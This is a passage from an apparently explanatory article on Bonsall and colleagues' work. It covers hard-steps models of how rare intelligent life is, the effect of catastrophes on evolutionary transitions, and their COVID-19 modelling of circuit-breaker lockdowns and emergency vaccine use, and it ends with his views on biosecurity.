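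Their alternative is also incomplete, because something had to produce the oxygen. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, argues that oxygen-producing photosynthesis is itself a good candidate for a critical step. It evolved once, in cyanobacteria, and every plant and alga acquired it from them. Watson also sees no reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years, so oxygen doesn't fully explain why one took so long to appear.

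Watson's compromise adds a total delay Δ to Carter's model, during which the next step cannot occur. The expected date of the last step becomes (nL + Δ)/(n + 1), where n is the number of steps and L is the length of time Earth is habitable. If L is about 5.7 billion years and there is no delay, four steps fit best. A delay of 1.5 billion years reduces this to two or three, counting the emergence of humans as one of them.

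Telescopes may eventually settle this disagreement. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, while Watson expects astronomers to find almost none with oxygen from photosynthesis. Oxygen together with methane would be strong evidence of life, but oxygen alone wouldn't be, since chemical processes that don't involve life can also produce it.

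### Early life and other routes to intelligence

The origin of life now looks like the weakest candidate for a critical step. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) uses a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, only about 200 million years after the oceans formed. He calculates odds of at least 13 to 1 in favor of a fast origin over a slow one, even after allowing for the selection effect. The previous best evidence, from carbon in ancient crystals, gave odds of about 9 to 1.

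Kipping warns that the new date may not hold up and that planets with Earth's conditions could be rare. Brewer and colleagues are more cautious. Using a somewhat later date, they conclude that life's early start doesn't rule out a very improbable origin. The disagreement matters little for intelligence, which could be rare even if microbes are everywhere. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues moved the origin of life to 4.2 billion years ago and the start of habitability to 4.3 billion, the weight their three-step model gave to a better than 1% chance rose only from 0.0022 to 0.0064.

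A more basic problem is the choice of transitions. The paper assumes that intelligent life elsewhere needs analogous ones, but its list comes from humanity's ancestry. Bacteria have had billions of years to produce something like a eukaryote by another route, and none of their surviving lineages has done so. The transitions may therefore be events in the history of one lineage rather than stages that life tends to go through. The astronomer Carl Sagan made a related point in the 1990s, that intelligence could be likely if there are many routes to it, even if each route is unlikely.

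Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if a much easier route existed, most civilisations would have taken it, and humans would probably find that their own history had been easier. This is a good argument against one easy route, but it is less effective against a large number of hard ones, since every civilisation would then have taken a hard route. Still, offsetting a one-in-a-trillion chance would take something like a trillion such routes.

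### What would change the answer

A second independent occurrence of a transition would be much more informative than an earlier date for the first. If a transition happened again within a period τ, the likelihood is multiplied by 1 − e^(−τ/β), which falls towards zero as the expected time β grows, so extremely slow rates are ruled out. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically improbable. Even eukaryotic fossils three billion years old would not rule out expected times above a trillion years.

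Bonsall gave Whitebloom the same argument in plain language. Life on Earth went through a series of hard steps that "we have only seen" once, so "the chance of finding complex life is quite rare". Finding it on another planet "would change the equation", but only if it were unrelated to ours. The paper predicts that any life on Mars would share an ancestor with life on Earth, so it wouldn't count as a second origin.

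The model also applies to planets around red dwarfs, small dim stars that typically last about a trillion years. The chance of completing n critical steps grows as L^n, where L is how long a planet stays habitable. A planet that stayed habitable 200 times as long as Earth would be 40,000 times as likely to complete two steps and 1.6 billion times as likely to complete four. If red dwarf planets were as suitable as Earth, nearly all observers would eventually live on them. Humans don't, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes these planets at least 10,000 times less suitable than Earth.

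One possible cause is tidal locking, which keeps one side of a planet facing its star. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) likewise finds that hard steps make it surprising that humans orbit a yellow star, unless tidally locked planets are uninhabitable.

The prediction assumes that humans are typical of all observers who will ever live, including those hundreds of billions of years from now. The universe is only 13.8 billion years old, so red dwarf planets have so far had at most 2.7 times Earth's habitable period. Among observers up to now, their advantage would be at most about sevenfold for two steps and fiftyfold for four. Brewer and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that red dwarfs probably don't host a large majority of all life. They add that yellow stars might support larger populations rather than more civilisations.

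### The self-indication assumption

The self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence, would overturn the 2021 result. It gives each hypothesis extra weight in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. If one possible universe contains ten civilisations like ours and another contains ten billion, the rule multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by a billion.

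Under this rule, each set of rates is weighted in proportion to its chance of producing intelligence. The model had divided by this same chance to correct for the selection effect, so the two cancel. The likelihood then falls as 1/β^n instead of levelling off, and extremely slow steps become implausible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show this themselves and accept that the assumption would greatly undermine their argument.

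Thomas's objection to the 2019 correction would have the same effect if it were extended to planets. "Intelligence arose on this planet" would then count as ordinary evidence, and it is more probable if the steps are easy than if they are hard. Whitmire argues similarly about the origin of life in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025). *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) explains that Carter gave life on Earth a probability of 1 whether its origin was easy or hard, since people are here either way. Whitmire instead asks how probable life on Earth was before it began, and on that basis its existence favours an easy origin.

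But humans single out Earth because they evolved on it, and the inhabitants of any other planet where intelligent life evolved could make the same argument about theirs. Thomas's reasoning is therefore harder to apply to planets than to the survival of a species already known to exist.

The self-indication assumption also has strange consequences. It practically guarantees, without any astronomical observations, that the universe is enormous or infinite. Brewer and colleagues give the example of a woman who has spent her whole life in a cell. Under a closely related rule and a log-uniform prior, she could be 99.9% sure, just from existing, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

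They propose multiplying the chance that a particular person exists, which rises with the number of observers, by the chance of picking her at random from all observers, which falls as that number grows. The two effects cancel, so her existence is evidence only that at least one observer was likely to arise somewhere. This rule has odd results too, since the last survivor of a catastrophe would have to treat being last as evidence that few people had ever lived.

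On this view, most of the 2021 argument holds, but its most extreme possibilities become less plausible. If the universe has N suitable planets, the chance of intelligence evolving on any one of them is unlikely to be far below 1/N, because then probably nobody would exist. The size of this effect depends on how far the universe extends beyond the part astronomers can see.

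## Evolutionary setbacks, pandemics and biosecurity, 2020 to 2026

In the 2021 model, evolutionary transitions such as the origin of eukaryotes are permanent, and only a lack of time can prevent intelligence from evolving. In reality, a large enough disaster could kill every organism that had made the latest transition, and the transition would have to happen again. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) add such setbacks to the model in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. They also use the model to test neocatastrophism, the hypothesis that frequent catastrophes, rather than improbable steps, delayed intelligent life across the galaxy.

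In the same years, Bonsall also co-wrote models of COVID-19 lockdowns and emergency vaccines, which deal with decisions that governments faced.

### A chain that can run backwards

The 2022 model is a chain of numbered states. A planet starts in state 0 and moves up one state with each of n transitions, which occur at a constant rate λ, until it reaches intelligence in state n. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also allow two other kinds of move. Catastrophes, at rate μ, send the planet back to an earlier state. (In the 2019 paper, μ was the extinction rate of a species.) Dead ends, at rate θ, take the planet off the path to intelligence, for instance because a rival form of life has already filled the niche.

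They measure time in habitable lifetimes, so μ = 100 means 100 catastrophes while the planet is habitable, or one every 52 million years if that period lasts 5.2 billion years. In most of their calculations λ is 0.001, so each transition would normally take a thousand times as long as the planet stays habitable.

As in the 2021 model, the calculation keeps only the successful histories. Write p_ij(t) for the chance of getting from state i to state j in time t. The probability that a successful planet is in state i at time t is then

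p_0i(t) × p_in(L − t) / p_0n(L)

The formula multiplies the chance of having reached state i by the chance of reaching intelligence in the remaining time, then divides by the overall chance of success. Without catastrophes or dead ends, it gives the same even spacing as Carter's argument, in which step k of n occurs, on average, k/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period.

### Why danger makes evolution look fast

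If burglars try to pick a lock that normally takes years to open, and a guard comes past at random, every ten minutes on average, nearly all of them will be caught. The few who succeed will have taken about ten minutes on average. A harder lock would reduce the number who succeed without changing how long they took.

A transition that must happen before the next catastrophe works in the same way. The chance that it happens after a time t, with no catastrophe first, is proportional to e^(−(λ+μ)t). The average wait in successful histories is therefore 1/(λ + μ), which is close to 1/μ when λ is tiny. At μ = 100, the wait is about 1% of the habitable period, even if the transition would normally take a thousand habitable periods.

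The word "accelerate" in the paper's title is easy to misread. In this part of the model, catastrophes make evolutionary success rarer, and the successes that remain happen quickly. In one example with six critical steps, life is still fragile after the first two, and any catastrophe before the third sends the planet back to state 0. At μ = 100, the chance of completing all six steps is more than 300 times lower than with no catastrophes.

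On the planets that succeed, the first three steps happen almost together and the other three are evenly spaced over the remaining time, so the history looks as if it had only four critical steps. Researchers had used the spacing of transitions to decide which ones could be critical. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall cite Watson's argument that replicating molecules, chromosomes and the modern genetic system all appeared within Earth's first few hundred million years, too close together for all three to be critical steps. That conclusion does not follow if life was defenceless until it had all three.

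The model explains why early steps might cluster, but not why the cluster came so early. With four apparent steps, the cluster would on average fall a fifth of the way through the habitable period, or about a billion years in. By the paper's earlier dates, life on Earth took roughly 0.4 billion years to appear. The cluster would come at least that early about 27% of the time, so Earth's history is consistent with the model.

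Dead ends can make even the first step happen early. If a planet in state 0 will soon fall into a dead end, life has to take the right path before then. As an example, which they call speculative, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that simpler genetic codes may have been easier to form from the available chemistry but unable to support much complexity. At θ = 100, the first critical step again takes about 1% of the habitable period. The effect weakens if catastrophes can clear away a dead end and let life try again without also destroying the progress made towards intelligence.

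### Were the last 500 million years unusual?

Life is over 3.5 billion years old, but much of its visible complexity appeared in the last 15% of that time. Most major groups of animals arose around 550 million years ago, followed by plants on land, vertebrates on land, larger brains and, within the past million years, language. If critical steps are evenly spaced in time, at most one or two of these developments could qualify.

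Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall show that more of them could be if complex life is easier to destroy. They give the last three of six steps rising catastrophe rates, each three times the one before. Each step then has less time to succeed than the previous one, and the gaps between steps shrink towards the present. They reason that a disaster can destroy all large-brained animals without destroying every land vertebrate, and every land vertebrate without ending multicellular life. The paper states this backwards, calling the disasters that would end large-brained lineages a subset of those that would end land vertebrates, but the model is correct.

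The idea works only if catastrophes are frequent enough. Language appeared less than about 10 million years after large brains. From its longest list of mass extinctions, the 2019 paper derived a rate of one every 30 million years. If catastrophes capable of killing every large-brained lineage struck at that rate, a gap that short would occur a little more than a quarter of the time. That is plausible, although it's doubtful that every event on the list would have been so deadly.

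Fossils offer little help in testing this, because the risk of catastrophe compresses a successful planet's history even if no catastrophe happens, and that risk leaves no fossil evidence. When steps are as unlikely as the model assumes, a planet hardly ever gets far enough to have a transition undone, let alone to repeat it, so a successful planet would usually have no reversed transitions in its past.

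Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall admit several other limits. Dividing evolution into a few improbable steps is a simplification. Some steps may have had to wait for a slow planetary process, such as the build-up of oxygen, which a constant rate cannot represent. The apparent acceleration may also be partly an illusion, because early evolution mostly changed molecules and cell structures, which fossilise much less well than bodies.

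### The case against neocatastrophism

If intelligence evolves easily, older civilisations should exist around some of the galaxy's hundreds of billions of stars, but astronomers see no sign of them. One proposed explanation, neocatastrophism, is that gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, powerful flashes of radiation, once kept resetting life across the galaxy. As the bursts became rarer, many planets had their first long period without one at about the same time, so other civilisations may exist but be as young as ours.

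To model neocatastrophism, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall assume five easy steps, each taking about a tenth of the habitable period. Without catastrophes, a planet would have a 97% chance of producing intelligence. Catastrophes start at 100 per habitable lifetime and become rarer, and they can undo only the last three steps. The starting rate favours neocatastrophism, since it is about three times the highest estimate the paper cites for bursts that cause mass extinctions, which is one every 170 million years. The lowest estimate is one every 13.8 billion years.

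They reject the hypothesis for two reasons. One is that, under the hypothesis, steps that catastrophes didn't threaten should have happened quickly. A gamma-ray burst mainly harms life on land and in shallow water. Yet eukaryotes took more than a billion years to evolve, and complex animals about another billion, even though both could have evolved in the sea. Carter's argument explains these delays as well as the late arrival of intelligence.

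The other reason is that when steps are easy, intelligence appears at widely spread times. Some planets get through the steps during a lucky gap between catastrophes, long before the galaxy becomes safe, so some civilisations should be hundreds of millions of years older than ours. Neocatastrophism was meant to explain why we don't see such civilisations.

The fossil record gives further reason to doubt that catastrophes were the obstacle to larger brains. Vertebrates reached land only about 340 million years ago, and for most of the time since, there have been animals big enough to carry a human-sized brain that did not evolve one. If catastrophes had been the obstacle, one might expect to find that brains repeatedly began to grow larger until an extinction interrupted them.

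The argument about oceans is convincing against gamma-ray bursts but would fail against a disaster that also devastated the deep sea. The argument about timing assumes that an older civilisation would be visible to us. Both arguments also address only the idea that catastrophes replace critical steps. History could have included both improbable steps and frequent catastrophes, in which case the estimate of about four critical steps may be too low and intelligence even rarer.

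### The October lockdown that England did not have

Bonsall's group published its first COVID-19 model in June 2020, in *How and When to End the COVID-19 Lockdown* (Rawson, Brewer and colleagues, 2020). The model divided the British population into people under lockdown and people outside it, who at first were mainly key workers. The group searched for the plan that would release the most people soonest without letting more than about 4 million be infected at once, their rough limit for the health service. The best plan was to release about half the population two to four weeks after the first peak and the rest three or four months later. Releasing everybody and locking down again whenever infections rose was more dangerous in the worst case.

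In the autumn the group applied the model to a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown with a fixed end. *Temporary “Circuit Breaker” Lockdowns Could Effectively Delay a COVID-19 Second Wave* (Rawson, Huntingford and Bonsall, 2020) simulated one starting on 1 October 2020. In the model, infections peaked in late January 2021 without the lockdown. A strict 20-day lockdown, during which each infected person infected 0.4 others on average, moved the peak to early April. A weak one, with an average of 1.2, moved it to late February.

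The peak was almost as high in every case. Few people catch the virus during a short lockdown, so nearly as many are still susceptible when it ends. The lockdown only delayed the peak, which would keep it away from the winter flu season. The delay turned out to be more useful than the model could show, because the model didn't include vaccination. According to *Lifting lockdown in 2021* (Haddon, Sasse and Tetlow, 2021), the UK had vaccinated 15 million people by February 2021 and was on course to reach its remaining priority groups by late March. If the peak had come in April, many of the most vulnerable people would already have been protected.

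Bonsall later told Whitebloom that the maths had shown a month's lockdown in October could push the peak to April. "Only with hindsight you can see we were right," he said, adding that the lockdown came at the end of November and the peak in winter. He describes the model fairly but gets the date of the lockdown wrong. England's second lockdown ran from 5 November to 2 December, as Haddon and colleagues record, and a third began on 6 January.

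The claim to have been right is also too strong. England never tried an October lockdown, so nobody knows whether it would have worked as predicted. The month-long lockdown in November didn't delay the peak until spring, although by then a new variant was spreading from Kent. The published paper appeared on 7 December, too late to change the decision.

The policy itself has since gained support. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* concludes that a circuit breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and milder, and might conceivably have made it unnecessary. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the inquiry described the response of the UK's four governments as often "too little, too late". But a separate modelling study, *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*, found that of the lockdown dates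 it compared, one close to the actual date of 5 November was best for reducing deaths and pressure on hospitals.

### When an unproven vaccine is the safer bet

A vaccine normally goes through three phases of human trials before the public can have it. In August 2020 the Pfizer vaccine had promising results from its early trials, but the first results from its large phase 3 trial were four months away. In *Risk-benefit analysis of emergency vaccine use*, Lewis and Bonsall (2022) ask whether a person would do better to take the vaccine at that stage or wait for the phase 3 results.

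Their formula for the net benefit is

P(I) × IFR × VE − SAER

P(I) is the chance of catching the disease during the wait, IFR is the chance that an infection kills, VE is the vaccine's efficacy and SAER is its risk of a serious adverse event. The formula favours waiting because it counts every serious adverse event as a death and leaves out any harm from COVID-19 short of death.

Nobody knew the efficacy or the side effects in advance, so Lewis and Bonsall used ranges of values. Their cautious assumptions give the vaccine a one-in-three chance of doing nothing and make it probably weak if it does work, for a mean efficacy of 17%. They also include a mean risk of a serious adverse event of about 0.3%, which is the estimate after starting with no knowledge of the risk and then seeing no serious harm among 300 volunteers. Under their optimistic assumptions, every level of efficacy is equally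 likely and side effects are as rare as with vaccines already in use.

They calculated the benefit for 441 combinations of infection risk and fatality risk. The person at highest risk in the model, someone very old who lives with an infected person, has a 40% chance of infection and a 20% chance of dying if infected.

| | Cautious assumptions | Optimistic assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean efficacy | 17% | 50% |
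| Mean risk of a serious adverse event | 0.3% | 0.014% |
| Risk of dying during the wait at which the vaccine breaks even | 2% | 0.03% |
| Fall in risk of death for the most endangered person | 2 percentage points as published, about 1 by the formula | 4 percentage points |

The published figure of 2 points appears to be a mistake. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.2 and by 0.17 gives 1.4%, and subtracting 0.3% leaves about 1%. The vaccine would then prevent one death for every 100 such people who took it early, not the paper's one in 50. A mean efficacy of 25% would give roughly the published result, so the calculation may have left out the one-in-three chance that the vaccine is useless. The conclusion still holds, because a very old person with an infected housemate benefits even from an unproven and probably poor vaccine.

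Few people are in that position. In countries with badly controlled epidemics, the chance of infection over three months was around 1%, and the fatality rate generally exceeded 1% only in people over 60. Someone with a 1% chance of infection and a 1% fatality rate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying during the wait, which is too low to justify the vaccine on either set of assumptions. Lewis and Bonsall therefore limit any recommendation to the groups that most countries prioritised anyway.

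They defend their assumptions by pointing to later trial results. The first three vaccines to report phase 3 results all had an efficacy above 50%, which had a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of happening under the cautious assumptions. These results somewhat overstate how well vaccine candidates perform, since the first to report are not a random sample. An earlier review found that about a third of vaccines entering phase 1 trials eventually win approval, rising to 85% of those that reach phase 3.

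No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared, but *Fast Methods for Drug Approval* raises a general problem that applies to it. In a pandemic, the evidence may be too thin to quantify a drug's benefits reliably, and small, short trials can miss rare harms. Lewis and Bonsall's cautious figure for side effects allows for rare harms that 300 volunteers would not reveal. It doesn't cover their main worry, that a vaccine could make the disease worse in people who later catch it. They calculate that the people at greatest risk would still benefit unless this risk reduced the expected efficacy to about 4%, but they concede that nobody knows how likely it is.

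The model also leaves out effects on everyone else. A weak early vaccine might interfere with a better one later, and a harmful one might turn the public against vaccination, but one that slowed transmission would protect people who hadn't taken it. Lewis and Bonsall think only large harms would outweigh the gains to people at high risk, but this is their judgement, not a result of the model. They make a stronger case against the rule, used by some regulators, that a vaccine must be at least 50% effective. Doctors routinely prescribe statins, which reduce cardiovascular disease by only about 25%.

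They recommend preparing for decisions about vaccines, as well as preparing the vaccines themselves, before the next pandemic. Researchers could work out in advance how often vaccine candidates with good early results succeed and how often they cause harm. Trials that deliberately infect volunteers could detect both benefit and harm much sooner than trials that wait for people to catch the disease.

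### What Bonsall wants from biosecurity

Bonsall made most of his public comments about biological threats in his interview with Whitebloom. The university's page is undated, but Whitebloom (2022) published a shortened version in *TIME FOR BIOLOGY* on 1 December 2022. They probably spoke in the summer of 2022, because Whitebloom mentions a very hot day and Bonsall refers to the decisions of October 2020 as two years old.

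Bonsall called for "a lot more resources" for biosecurity and said it should become part of the national infrastructure. "If I were going to push anything, that would be it," he told Whitebloom. He had already been working on biosecurity proposals six months before the pandemic began. In the interview, he didn't give a budget or name a programme.

He also wants policies for dual-use research, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. For example, a method for editing a virus might help to make a vaccine or a weapon. He thinks regulation has fallen behind and that it should be much clearer who sets the standards, though he left open whether that should be a government department or a new body.

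Bonsall also thinks biologists need to be able to trace where a new pathogen has spread and whether it came from a bat, a bird or a laboratory. His group, the Mathematical Ecology Research Group, describes plans to simulate how the first viruses arose, for example from genes that escaped from cells or from cells that lost most of their parts. It hopes the models will also help with attribution, which means identifying where a biological agent came from. The link seems distant, since the origin of viruses billions of years ago is a very different problem from the origin of one outbreak.

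By contrast, he thinks gene editing is regulated too strictly, as his comparison of edited mosquitoes with imported weevils showed. He conceded that "it could all go wrong" but said scientists understand how to limit the spread of an edited gene, and he blamed poor communication for some of the public's unease. Asking for tighter control of dangerous pathogens and lighter control of edited mosquitoes is consistent if rules should depend on how much harm an organism could do rather than on how it was made. He had a stake in the matter because he was working on edited mosquitoes at the time.

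Bonsall mentions AI in the interview only as a method that biologists need to learn, and he does not appear to have taken a public position on its risks.

### After 2022

The joint work on extinction and intelligent life seems to have ended, or at least paused, before the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. The newest papers on the Mathematical Ecology Research Group's page about existential risk are the 2022 catastrophe model and the 2022 vaccine analysis. Both list Oxford's zoology department as the authors' only address, so at least this part of the collaboration was formally based in Bonsall's department by then.

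Bonsall has stayed at Oxford. In January 2026, St Peter's College's *Our People* page still listed him and described his research as population biology and the mathematics of the life sciences "(and beyond)". It did not mention human extinction, biosecurity or life on other planets.
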